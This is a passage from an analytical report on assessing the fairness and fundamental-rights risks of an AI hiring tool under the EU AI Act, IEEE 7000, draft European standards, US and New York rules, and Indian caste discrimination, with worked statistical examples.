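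Whichever method it chooses, the service will probably learn more by asking people about cases than by asking them for definitions. Few people have a definition of fairness ready, but most can compare two anonymised files, one with a career gap and one without, and say which candidate should be put forward to the employer first. If the interviewer then changes the reason for the gap from illness to prison, the answers will start to show what people mean by a fair ranking.

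The most developed procedure for turning such answers into requirements is IEEE 7000, a standard that the engineers' association IEEE approved in 2021. It also exists as an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), which obliges its users to take account of what people value in the culture that will receive the system. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, explain how it works. For the hiring tool, the steps would be roughly these:

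1. The company describes the tool and its setting, and brings together representatives of those it affects, including jobseekers, caseworkers and employers.
2. A "value lead", who knows both ethics and engineering, asks them three questions. What good and harm would the tool do if many offices used it? How would it change people's character over time? Which principles do the project's members think society must preserve? The questions come from utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics. If the local culture has its own philosophical or spiritual tradition, the team adds a fourth question based on it.
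3. The team groups the answers under core values, and fills gaps from the law and from philosophy. Under "fairness", jobseekers in Cluj might have said that they want no penalty for looking after relatives.
4. Managers and representatives rank the core values. They consider, among other things, whether the tool is good for society, whether it treats people merely as a means, and what existing ethical guidelines require.
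5. The team turns each value into a requirement, with a testable threshold where possible. For example, adding a two-year caring gap to a file must not move it down by more than three places in 300.
6. The team works out what could prevent the tool from meeting each requirement, designs safeguards, and records the whole chain in a register.

The register improves on an ordinary consultation because an outsider can use it to trace the three places back to what someone in Cluj said. But ISO/IEC/IEEE state in the standard's notices that following the procedure doesn't amount to complying with the law.

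The procedure also takes a lot of work. Across three case studies, participants named an average of 16 to 19 values each, and students who examined a Viennese telemedicine start-up found 54 possible harms and 63 benefits, all of which someone has to sort. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, estimated that the method changed 80 to 85% of how one designs a system, though he said he would use it again. In the telemedicine case, the team started after management had fixed the business purpose, and management was reluctant to change it. The Irish company, with a finished product to sell, would be in the same position. These reports come from the standard's vice-chair and a member of its working group, so a less committed team might find the benefits smaller.

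Spiekermann and Winkler also warn that a ready-made list of values can influence which values people name. One group of students read such a list before studying a system that tracked older customers in a fashion shop, and they named privacy as the main issue. Another group skipped the list and talked to the customers, who mostly wanted help from the staff. The warning is sensible, but the comparison doesn't confirm it, because the second group also visited the shop, and the visit alone could explain the difference. If it does, the company would have a good reason to spend time in the Cluj office.

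A more serious weakness is that managers help to rank the values. Oguine and colleagues criticise consultation in which communities supply local knowledge but have no veto, and IEEE 7000 doesn't guarantee them one. Jobseekers could rank fairness first and still find it fourth in the final ranking. The employment service could prevent this by stating in its contract that certain requirements need the jobseekers' agreement, but it would have to accept delays when they refuse.

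The fourth question, about local tradition, is risky because someone must decide which tradition counts and who can explain it. For Pune, the company might hire a professor of Indian philosophy, who could explain duty in classical Hindu texts very well without mentioning that many Indian surnames reveal caste. A Dalit applicant would probably raise that early on. Muslim, Christian and Buddhist applicants might not recognise the tradition as theirs. The company would do better to recruit people from several groups, ask them separately, and record their disagreements in the register, with the name of whoever decided between them.

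## Assessing risks to people's rights and deciding which are acceptable

The register from Cluj might include a requirement that a two-year caring gap move no one down by more than three places. No version of the tool will meet that requirement for every file, so someone has to decide how many failures are acceptable, and for whom. The AI Act splits this work between the seller of a high-risk system (the "provider"), who runs a risk management system under Article 9, and some of the buyers ("deployers"), who carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27.

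### The provider's risk management

Article 9 describes a cycle that the provider repeats throughout the system's life. For the hiring tool it would go roughly like this:

1. The Irish company identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the tool as intended. One is that the tool excludes a qualified applicant because illness left a gap in her work history.
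2. It estimates how serious each risk is, including under foreseeable misuse, such as caseworkers never opening the lower files.
3. Once the tool is on sale, it adds any risks that its monitoring reveals.
4. It reduces the risks in a fixed order. It changes the design as far as is technically feasible, then adds controls for what remains, such as a warning on files the tool can't read, and then informs its customers and trains them where appropriate.
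5. It tests the tool against measures and thresholds that it set beforehand.

At the end, the company has to judge that the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk are both acceptable. It must also consider whether the tool is likely to harm minors or other vulnerable groups.

The article covers only risks that the company can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by giving customers adequate technical information. If the employment service gives its caseworkers thirty seconds per file, the company can warn against this but can't hire more caseworkers. This is one reason for a second assessment by the employment service.

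### The deployer's assessment

*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), lists who has to carry out the second assessment: public bodies, private bodies that provide public services, firms that score people's credit, and insurers that use AI to price life or health cover. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

Article 27 names six things that the deployer must describe:

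| Element | What the Romanian service might write |
|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | Caseworkers use the ranking to choose about 20 of 300 applicants to send to an employer |
| How long and how often | Daily for two years, for every office vacancy |
| The people and groups it is likely to affect | Registered jobseekers, including disabled people, Roma and the long-term unemployed |
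| The specific risks of harm to them | The tool misses photographed certificates and marks down gaps caused by illness |
| Human oversight | For each vacancy, a caseworker reads 30 files chosen at random from the lower part of the list |
| What it will do if the harm occurs | A named official corrects the file within ten days, and the office suspends the tool after a set number of upheld complaints |

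The list is exhaustive, as Gill-Pedro points out, and it doesn't require the service to consult jobseekers or to conclude that the risks are acceptable. On consultation, a recital says only that deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders". A service could describe a serious risk accurately, submit the form and then start using the tool without breaching Article 27.

It might still breach other law, because a public body has to respect people's rights whether or not it has filled in a form. FRA treats reducing the risks beforehand as an implied and essential part of the assessment, although the article mentions only what to do afterwards. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, recommended that the Commission remove any doubt by issuing guidance that makes preventing violations the main purpose and takes its benchmarks from human rights standards. If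 Gill-Pedro is right that Article 27 is only a minimum, the service can in any case add its own consultation and final verdict.

### The official template and the amended wording

The official form is still a draft. The European Commission published it on 16 November 2026 and will take comments until 15 January 2027, according to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The Commission's AI Office wrote the questions with FRA's help, and they follow the order of the six elements. Deployers had until 4 December to volunteer for a trial of the draft on one of their own systems. From December 2027, deployers will have to use the final template, send the completed form to the market surveillance authority, and update it when something in it changes.

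The wording of Article 27 has also changed, presumably through the July amendment. Mishcon's *Article 27* has the 2024 text, under which the rights assessment "shall complement" the data protection impact assessment that EU law already requires for risky uses of personal data. Another online edition of *Article 27* has the newer wording, under which the deployer may refer to sections of the data protection assessment or include parts of it, and the template must allow this. The change will save officials from describing the same database twice, but it may also encourage an office to paste in its data protection assessment and regard the job as nearly done, even though a tool can handle every certificate lawfully and still exclude the wrong people.

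### What organisations were already doing

FRA's interviews suggest this worry is realistic. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, its researchers spoke to 26 people from providers and deployers and to 12 experts, in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. They asked about AI in asylum, education, employment, policing and prisons, and public benefits. None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly checked data protection, technical performance and legal or business risks, and some also looked for bias.

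The people who worked on recruitment had the most experience with bias. One provider used nationality as a stand-in for ethnicity, because CVs often leave ethnicity out. One deployer had measured bias by gender and age, which raised colleagues' awareness but led to no new process or policy. A respondent from another provider said that customers had shown too little interest in rights to prompt internal guidelines. A large customer such as the Romanian service could therefore change a provider's practices by asking about rights.

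Nobody interviewed about employment mentioned the right to engage in work, which is in Article 15 of the EU Charter. FRA also lists the right of access to placement services, in Article 29. That right may be the most relevant to the bookkeeper in Cluj, because the tool is part of the free placement service.

FRA's most worrying case is a system that assesses prisoners' behaviour, including their risk of violence. Its operator reported that two audits had found no bias in the variables it used, but an expert told FRA that it appeared to systematically rate Roma prisoners as higher risk. Both could be right, because an audit of the variables may miss bias against a group that none of them records. The Irish company could make the same mistake if it relied on confirming that its tool never reads an applicant's ethnicity.

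Respondents in every field relied heavily on human oversight to catch errors, although FRA warns that overseers may trust the output too much.

The sample was small and the duties did not yet apply, so the study can't establish how common these habits are. Only seven of the interviews concerned employment, three of them with experts. A recruiter may also worry about turning away good candidates without describing this as a concern about the right to work. The lack of any structured method is harder to dismiss, because organisations that agree to discuss rights with an EU agency are probably among the more careful.

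### Two methods that start from context

Several bodies have published methods that would fill this gap. One is the Council of Europe's HUDERIA, which the committee that drafted the Framework Convention adopted in November 2024. It is not binding, so governments that join the convention may use it, adapt it or choose another method.

HUDERIA begins with a context-based risk analysis. The assessors look at what the system is for, how its makers built it and where people will use it, and they consider early on whether AI is a suitable answer to the problem. In Cluj, this step should show that jobseekers have no other public employment service. The assessors then plan how to involve the people affected, and consider how their own backgrounds might limit what they notice. Next they rate each possible harm by how serious it is, how many people it would affect, whether anyone could undo it and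 how likely it is. Finally they plan measures to avoid the harm if possible, then to reduce it, then to restore what people have lost, and last to compensate them.

CECU (2025), a Spanish consumer federation, lists stakeholder engagement, the order of measures and the option to stop among HUDERIA's strengths. But it is concerned that the Council of Europe was still developing the tools for engagement, a significant gap in a method that relies on engagement.

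UNESCO published its Ethical Impact Assessment in 2023 to help governments apply its Recommendation, and wrote it mainly for officials who buy AI systems. In the first part, officials describe the project, check whether AI is a proportionate way to reach the goal, and plan whom to consult. In the second, they go through UNESCO's principles one at a time, from safety and fairness to public awareness, and record the procedures in place and the good or harm the system may do.

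The two methods would lead the service to ask different questions about culture. HUDERIA treats culture as part of the setting and counts a cultural harm if it affects human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If families around Cluj expect daughters to nurse sick parents, the assessors should ask whether the penalty for a career gap falls mostly on women, which could be indirect sex discrimination. UNESCO's Recommendation treats diversity as valuable in itself and encourages governments to examine whether language technology drives out dialects and local forms of expression. An official who followed that advice would also ask whether Hungarian speakers might start applying in Romanian because the tool ranks them higher when they do.

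The service would do better to start from HUDERIA for Article 27, because the article is about rights, and borrow the question about language from UNESCO. Either method needs people who can answer the questions. FRA cites a pilot of a similar Dutch template in which some participating government organisations lacked the expertise to carry out the assessment. A county employment office in Romania will probably have the same difficulty.

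### The draft standard on acceptable risk

Assessors can use these methods to list and rank harms, but the methods don't set a limit on how much harm is acceptable. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also known as prEN 18228, is the draft European standard that will support Article 9, and it went to national members for comment in May 2026. It requires providers to establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability but does not specify acceptable risk levels".

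That sentence comes almost word for word from ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. Leaving the level of acceptable risk open makes sense there too, since the standard covers devices as different as thermometers and heart valves.

A rule that the tool may wrongly exclude at most 2% of qualified applicants is "objective" because anyone with the data can check it, but the 2% could still be a guess. The draft's annex on the evidence behind such criteria may discourage pure guesswork. A provider also has to take account of the "state of the art", which the draft defines as what is generally accepted as good practice. A company whose tool missed far more certificates than its competitors' tools would therefore struggle to call the result acceptable.

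The Irish company still makes most of the decisions. It sets the level and chooses what to compare the tool with. It decides how serious a wrong exclusion is, and whether to judge such exclusions in total or separately for each group. The draft makes management responsible for the policy for setting criteria, so in practice a few managers in Dublin would decide.

Annex C gives guidance on fundamental rights but adds no requirements. According to the contents list of the German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), one part deals with how legal protection of rights varies. It covers who is legally obliged to respect a right, and the right's scope, strength and character. Another part covers how to assess the extent of an interference with a right.

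The legal protections relevant to the hiring tool vary considerably between the three countries. Irish equality law names nine grounds of discrimination, and one of them, family status, can protect someone who looks after a disabled adult at home. Romania's list is longer and ends with "any other criterion", so a carer could argue that it covers them but might not succeed. In India, the constitutional ban on caste discrimination in employment applies to state jobs, so it does not directly bind the private firm in Pune. The company could write a separate criterion for each country or one strict enough for all three, but copying the Irish list would leave out caste.

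The draft carries a warning that it is not a European Standard and may change. A provider that followed it today would have a sensible procedure but no presumption of conformity.

### One tool, two verdicts

Suppose the company tests the tool on 5,000 qualified applicants and compares it with the service's own staff. The tool wrongly excludes 100 of them, and the staff would exclude 150. Among the 100 disabled applicants in the test, the tool excludes 8 and the staff would exclude 3.

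| Applicants | Number | Tool wrongly excludes | Staff would wrongly exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled | 100 | 8 (8.0%) | 3 (3.0%) |
| Others | 4,900 | 92 (1.9%) | 147 (3.0%) |
| All | 5,000 | 100 (2.0%) | 150 (3.0%) |

The tool makes a third fewer mistakes than the staff, so it meets the criterion that it must not make more mistakes in total. But disabled applicants are almost three times as likely to lose out with the tool, so it fails if the criterion is that no group may do worse than it would with the staff. Both criteria are objective, and a company could adopt either under the draft standard.

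Article 9 requires the company to judge each hazard as well as the whole, but the company also decides what counts as a hazard. If it lists "the tool excludes a qualified applicant", it will look at the bottom row and be satisfied. If it lists "the tool marks down gaps caused by illness", it has to look at the 8. The duty to consider vulnerable groups supports the second description, and a supervisor ought to insist on it.

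The company might try to keep a single total and give more weight to the disabled applicants, since they may have fewer other chances of work. If each of their wrongful exclusions counts *w* times as much as anyone else's, the tool and the staff come out equal when:

92 + 8*w* = 147 + 3*w*, so *w* = 11

The company would have to count the exclusion of a disabled applicant more than eleven times as heavily before the total favoured rejecting the tool. Few managers would choose such a weight, and fewer would want to defend it in public. The weight has little effect on the total because the other group is 49 times as large, and a smaller minority would need an even higher weight.

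Eight and three are also small numbers, so the difference between them could be due to chance. Suppose the tool's eight include the three people the staff would exclude. The tool and the staff then disagree about five disabled applicants, and the staff are right every time. If neither were really better, five disagreements would all go the same way about one time in sixteen. This result is some evidence that the tool is worse, but not proof, so the company should test more files from disabled applicants before it decides. If it looked only at the total, it would have no reason to run that test.

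### Whether rights can be handled as risks

The draft standard treats a risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, as product safety does. Some lawyers object that this method doesn't suit rights. An airbag injures a few people and saves many more, and regulators allow it because every driver is safer with one than without. The hiring tool also does better overall, making 50 fewer mistakes than the staff, but it raises disabled applicants' chance of wrongful exclusion from 3% to 8%. The gains go to other people, who can't agree to the exchange on disabled applicants' behalf. A right not to suffer discrimination exists partly to protect a small group from harm that is justified by larger gains to others.

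The usual reply is that human rights law weighs interests too. It forbids torture whatever the benefits, but it allows conditional limits on most other rights. Under Article 52 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limit must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and be necessary and proportionate to an aim of general interest or to the protection of other people's rights. EU equality law applies a similar test to indirect discrimination. A neutral-looking rule that puts disabled people at a disadvantage can be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, though an employer may also have to make reasonable adjustments.

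These tests use the same figures as the risk calculation but take the questions in a different order. The service's aim, filling vacancies quickly with qualified people, is legitimate, and the tool helps to achieve it. The next question is whether the service could achieve it with less harm to disabled applicants. It could, for example, let them ask for a caseworker to read their file in place of the tool. If all 100 asked, and the caseworkers did as well as in the test, the wrongful exclusions would come to:

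92 + 3 = 95

That is fewer than with the tool alone or with the staff alone. At five minutes a file, the extra reading would take a little over eight hours. Not everyone will want to disclose a disability, but even if only half of the disabled applicants asked, the expected total would be between 97 and 98. So the additional harm to disabled applicants is unnecessary, and the service does not have to decide whether 50 fewer mistakes overall can justify it. The tool would have passed the criterion based on the total without anyone looking for the alternative.

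FRA recommends the same order. In the last of its four steps, the assessor asks whether the interference with rights is necessary, and then whether the risk is acceptable given the benefits and the other ways to reach the goal, including ways without AI.

Some methods also restrict how risks can be scored and combined. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) advises EU-funded researchers and is not official guidance on the Act. As *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes the method, researchers rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each right separately. They don't use numerical scores or average across rights. A company using this method couldn't offset discrimination with better privacy. It could still average over people within a single right, such as the right to engage in work, which is how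 the average hid the 8 among the 100.

The reply from proportionality also has limits. If the caseworkers had also excluded 8 disabled applicants, there would be no easy alternative, and someone would have to weigh the harm against the benefit without a formula. Reasonable people would disagree about the result. A company is also not a neutral judge of whether its own product is proportionate. FRA notes that providers and deployers can assess risks to rights, but only a court can ultimately decide whether a violation has taken place.

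The objection is therefore a convincing case against using a single total and against letting the company make the final decision, but it doesn't show that counting is wrong. Without the count for disabled applicants, nobody would have known that the tool treated them worse. The service can get that count only if the company has made it, and the company will have set its criteria long before the service fills in its own assessment. So the service should ask in its tender for the error rate in each group it expects the tool to affect, and for the rule the company used to decide that the rate was low enough.

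## Choosing a measure of fairness for the place of use

Comparing error rates between groups is one way to measure fairness. A regulator may instead compare how many people from each group the tool puts forward, and the same list can be fair by one measure and unfair by the other. So before the Irish company tests the tool, someone has to choose a measure, the groups to compare, and the size of gap that counts as a problem.

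### Three measures

Say that the tool "selects" an applicant when it ranks them high enough for a caseworker to send their file to an employer. The three measures that matter most for hiring are:

- **Equal selection rates.** Each group's selection rate is *S* = selected ÷ applicants, and the measure requires *S* to be the same for every group.
- **The selection-rate ratio.** This is one group's *S* divided by the *S* of the most-selected group. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and a lower ratio means a wider gap.
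- **Equal success rates among the qualified.** Each group's success rate is *T* = qualified applicants selected ÷ qualified applicants, and the measure requires *T* to be the same for every group.

Selection rates require only counts of how many people applied and how many were selected. For the success rate, caseworkers also have to decide who was qualified, which takes time and brings in their opinions.

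### How a perfect tool can fail

Suppose 200 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for office jobs, and the tool selects every qualified applicant and nobody else.

| Group | Applicants | Qualified | Selected | Selection rate | Success rate among the qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 120 | 120 | 60% | 100% |
| B | 100 | 40 | 40 | 40% | 100% |

The selection-rate ratio is 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67. Under an American guideline, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, is a warning sign, so the tool fails that test. It passes on success rates because no qualified applicant in either group was rejected.

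The company can't adjust the tool to satisfy both measures. As long as the tool selects only qualified people, a group's selection rate is the share of the group that is qualified, *q*, multiplied by its success rate:

*S* = *q* × *T*, so *S*(B) ÷ *S*(A) = [*q*(B) ÷ *q*(A)] × [*T*(B) ÷ *T*(A)]

The share qualified is 40% in group B and 60% in group A, so equal success rates always give a ratio of 0.67. To reach 0.80, group B's success rate would have to be 1.2 times group A's. Group B's rate is already 100%, so group A's would have to fall to 83%. The tool would turn away 20 qualified people from group A without benefiting anyone in group B. To keep the total at 160, the company could replace six qualified people from group A with six unqualified people from group B, which would bring the ratio to 0.81.

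Selection rates can still be useful, because the success rate depends on somebody's verdict about who is qualified. Suppose that 20 of the 60 "unqualified" people in group B hold the right certificate, from a school that neither the caseworkers nor the tool recognised. Then 60 of the 100 are qualified, the same share as in group A, and the tool found only 40 of them. Group B's true success rate is 67%, but it was reported as 100% because the caseworkers and the tool made the same mistake. The low ratio of selection rates would have given someone a reason to check those verdicts.

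So for Cluj it makes sense to compute both and to treat a low ratio as a reason to recheck who counts as qualified.

### The same results, cut two ways

The result also depends on which groups the company compares. Suppose the tool selects 190 of 400 applicants.

| Comparison | More-selected group | Less-selected group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By sex | 100 of 200 men (50%) | 90 of 200 women (45%) | 0.90 |
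| By community | 160 of 300 in the larger community (53%) | 30 of 100 in the smaller one (30%) | 0.56 |

A company that checked only sex would report a comfortable 0.90 for the same ranking of the same 400 people. The gap between the sexes is small enough to be due to chance, but in groups of this size, chance would hardly ever produce a gap as wide as the one between the communities.

Combining the categories can reveal a disparity that neither row of the table would show. Those 30 people from the smaller community might be 22 of its 50 men and 8 of its 50 women. The women's selection rate would then be 16%, compared with 55% for women in the larger community, a ratio of 0.29.

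The company cannot use a statistical method to determine which community to look at. It has to learn that from people who know how employers in that town distinguish between communities.

### Caste in India

In Pune, one of those lines is caste, a traditional South Asian ranking of hereditary groups that placed Dalits, whom others treated as untouchable, at the bottom. In a 2007 study, Thorat and Attewell answered job advertisements from private Indian companies with matched applications under different surnames. The odds of a callback were about two-thirds as high for applicants with Dalit surnames as for those with high-caste Hindu surnames. A tool trained on those companies' decisions could pick up the same preference.

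The evidence on AI systems is newer and more mixed. *Invisible Filters* (2025) compared language models' scores for interviews with British and Indian jobseekers. The Indian interviews scored lower even without names, but changing the names to suggest another caste made no significant difference. *Sima AIunty* (2026) tested five families of models on real matrimonial profiles, varying only the candidate's caste and income. The models rated same-caste matches up to about 30% higher than matches between castes, and further penalized Dalit candidates.

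The matchmaking result shows that the models have learned the caste hierarchy. It doesn't show that they would apply it when hiring accountants, because the prompts asked for judgements from the viewpoint of a bride or groom of a stated caste, on questions such as social acceptance. The interview result is closer to hiring, but it tested only names, and a CV can also suggest caste through a village, school or scholarship.

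Once the Pune firm has decided to check caste, it has to choose which groups to compare. The government's categories (Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes, Other Backward Classes and everyone else) are convenient because many applicants hold certificates for them. But Indian law admits only Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists to the Scheduled Castes, so the official list would put a Dalit Christian in some other group. Each category also contains hundreds of communities with very different fortunes. Dalit organisations in Maharashtra could probably say quickly which distinctions matter to recruiters there, and the company should ask them before it settles on the groups.

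Caste can matter outside India. In 2020 California's civil rights agency sued the networking company Cisco over alleged discrimination against a Dalit engineer. An Irish customer that receives many applications from India might therefore want the same check.

### Who makes the choices under each rule

| Rule | Measure | Groups | Gap that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US four-fifths guideline, which the responsible agency voted to rescind in December 2026 | Selection-rate ratio | Sex and five racial or ethnic groups | Below 0.80, with exceptions |
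| New York City's Local Law 144 | Selection-rate ratio | Sex, race and ethnicity | None set |
| EU discrimination law | None fixed | Grounds listed in EU and national law | A court decides in each case |
| Private hiring in India | The firm chooses | The firm chooses | The firm chooses |

### The four-fifths guideline and its withdrawal

Four US agencies adopted the four-fifths guideline in 1978 in their *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. One of them was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination. Under the guidelines, a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally "evidence of adverse impact" (EEOC, 2024). A smaller gap may still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. Evidence of a gap beyond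 the four-fifths threshold may be discounted if the numbers are small or a recruitment drive has brought in an unusual pool of applicants.

An employer with a low ratio could still defend its procedure by showing that it was valid for the job. The perfect tool in the first example should pass at that stage.

The guidelines also specify which groups to compare. Employers keep records by sex and by whether applicants are Black, American Indian, Asian, Hispanic or white. If the Indian firm copied this list, it would class practically all its applicants in Pune as "Asian" and could compare them only by sex. It would then report a ratio of 0.90 and miss the ratio of 0.56 between communities.

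In June 2026 the US Justice Department declared the guidelines unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that nearly every hiring requirement affects some group more than others, and that employers who fear liability will start choosing people by race to improve their figures. Employers are supposed to be able to prove a test valid instead, but the guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for one type of validation study alone. Under the department's reading, an employer only has to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, though statistics could still help prove intentional discrimination.

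On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the selection guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Employers can still be liable for disparate impact under the Civil Rights Act. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC had planned for the change to take effect in January 2027 and had said it would not alter how other agencies apply the guidelines. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) had already warned employers that the Justice Department's June opinion did not mean they could stop monitoring their hiring tests.

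The Justice Department has a point about incentives, because an employer that cared only about the ratio would make the six swaps that bring the perfect tool to 0.81. That is a reason not to use 0.80 as a target, but the threshold was still useful as a signal to investigate. Without one, an employer can leave a ratio of 0.56 unexamined for years.

### New York's ratio without a pass mark

New York City kept the ratio but set no minimum for it. Under Local Law 144, as *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) summarises it, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary with the ratios for each group and notify candidates. Penalties start at $500. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.30 can still comply with this law, though a rejected applicant might be able to use the figure in a claim under another law.

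The city's rules adapt the ratio for tools that give scores by having the auditor compare the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, tried this on theoretical examples and found that it can underestimate bias, because it ignores how scores are distributed on either side of the median. Suppose the tool in Cluj scores 300 applicants, and 100 of the 200 in group A and 50 of the 100 in group B score above the median. The ratio is a perfect 1.00. But the caseworker sends only the top 20 to the employer, and 19 of them could be from group A. The selection rates would then be 9.5% and 1%, a ratio of about 0.11. The employment service should therefore compare selection rates at the cut-off its caseworkers actually use.

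*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also don't specify whether the auditor should test the tool alone or the whole process around it. For example, a caseworker who skips unfamiliar surnames would affect the results only if the audit covered the whole process.

Few employers have published audits or notices. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had students check 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider can't tell whether the other employers broke the law, because many may not use such tools, and an employer can decide for itself that its software has too little influence on hiring to be covered.

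The city's enforcement agency apparently had the same difficulty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called enforcement of the law "ineffective" (quoted in DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The agency had found one case of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 among the same companies (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). According to the Comptroller's press release, the agency struggled most when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). The agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

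The published ratios also probably look better than the full set of results would. An employer with a bad result has good reason to drop the tool or not publish the result, and the penalty for a first violation is only $500.

### Judging case by case in the EU

EU law has no counterpart to the four-fifths guideline. Courts decide how large a disadvantage must be before a neutral rule can count as indirect discrimination.

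Courts don't always agree on how to measure unequal treatment. A British rule once let employees claim unfair dismissal only after two years' service, a condition that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met. In 1999 the EU's Court of Justice thought that this gap, a ratio of 0.89, did not look large enough on its face, but added that a smaller gap might count if it lasted for years. The House of Lords then decided by a majority that the gap did count, but found the rule justified. In a 2015 case from Bulgaria, an electricity company had mounted its meters at least six metres up in a mostly Roma district and within easy reach elsewhere. The EU Court considered the stigma as well as the inconvenience, and did not use selection rates.

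In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell conclude from such cases that no single formula can replace judges, who choose the comparison group, the kind of evidence and the size of gap that matters to suit each dispute. They propose that companies report a standard statistic and leave the verdict to courts. The statistic compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of those selected, first overall and then among people who are alike in some legitimate respect. In the first example, group B makes up 43% of the people rejected and 25% of those selected, but the disparity disappears among qualified applicants because the tool rejected none of them.

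Someone still has to decide which respects are legitimate. If the company compares only applicants without career gaps, it may hide a penalty that falls mostly on women.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their company built to automate New York's tests. They could build it because New York had prescribed the calculation, but they still had problems with how reliable the data was and which groups it included. It seems that software can calculate any of these figures but can't establish that a gap is lawful. Still, the Irish company can't wait for a judge each time it retrains the tool, so it needs a figure to act on in the meantime.

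### Bias that the provider and deployer do not want

A draft European standard, prEN 18283, dated November 2026, is supposed to help with that. DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) sets out its scope. The standard covers bias in the data and from the design of the algorithm. The bias it addresses includes any that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", judged by what those two have specified for the system.

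The draft relies on the specification to separate the preferences a ranking tool should lose from those it may keep. If the Irish company writes that the tool should rank long-serving employees higher, it wanted the resulting gap between people with and without career breaks. If the specification doesn't mention people from villages, nobody has said that a gap between them and city applicants is unwanted. Rejected applicants, who are neither provider nor deployer, have no say in the wording.

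The phrase applies only "in the context of the AI Act", and Article 10 requires providers to look for biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A company therefore can't make a penalty for Roma applicants acceptable by stating that the penalty is intended. It has the most freedom over differences that the law doesn't clearly cover, which include many local differences.

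Companies have not used such freedom very carefully. *Invisible Filters* cites a 2020 review of commercial hiring algorithms, in which Raghavan and colleagues found that vendors often defined bias vaguely or inconsistently. Earlier European documents do not settle which measure to use either. CEN/CENELEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2023) describes techniques for measuring bias. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, examined two more recent documents and concluded that both avoid the question of what bias is.

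Davis and Schmidt doubt that standards bodies can decide which measure of fairness suits the place of use. The bodies' experts arguably lack the legitimacy to settle the question themselves, but they may never find agreement among companies, activists and governments. A standard could also end up too vague to guide anyone or too rigid for the variety of systems and societies it covers. The wording of prEN 18283 seems to let its drafters avoid this dilemma by leaving the hardest part of the decision to each provider and its customers.

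A customer can benefit from this, because the phrase also mentions the deployer. The Romanian service could insist that the specification list gaps affecting Roma, Hungarian speakers, disabled people and carers as unwanted, and state the measure and threshold for each. It would have to do so before signing the contract, while the company still wants the sale.

### Permission to use sensitive data

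Checking for a gap between Roma and other applicants requires knowing who is Roma. EU data protection law normally prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health and a few other sensitive subjects. The AI Act makes an exception for bias checks, which was originally in Article 10(5) and covered only providers of high-risk systems. The July 2026 amendment moved the exception to Article 4a and extended it to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems.

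The text is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Besides being strictly necessary, the processing must meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. Technical limits prevent reuse of the data, with strong security such as pseudonymisation.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
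4. No other party receives or sees the data.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed the data and why nothing else would do.

The EU's data protection authorities had asked for such limits in a joint opinion of January 2026. According to the National Law Review, they wanted such processing to remain strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope.

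The ban on sharing makes the hiring tool harder to check, because the company has the software and the employment service works with the jobseekers. If the service has recorded that an applicant is Roma, it can't simply send that record to the company in Dublin. But it can run the check itself, since deployers now have permission, and send the company only the totals, such as 30 selected out of 100. Totals for groups of that size would not identify anyone. The company would have to supply a version of the tool that caseworkers can test without its engineers watching.

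Deletion causes a smaller problem, since next year's check will need a new set of data.

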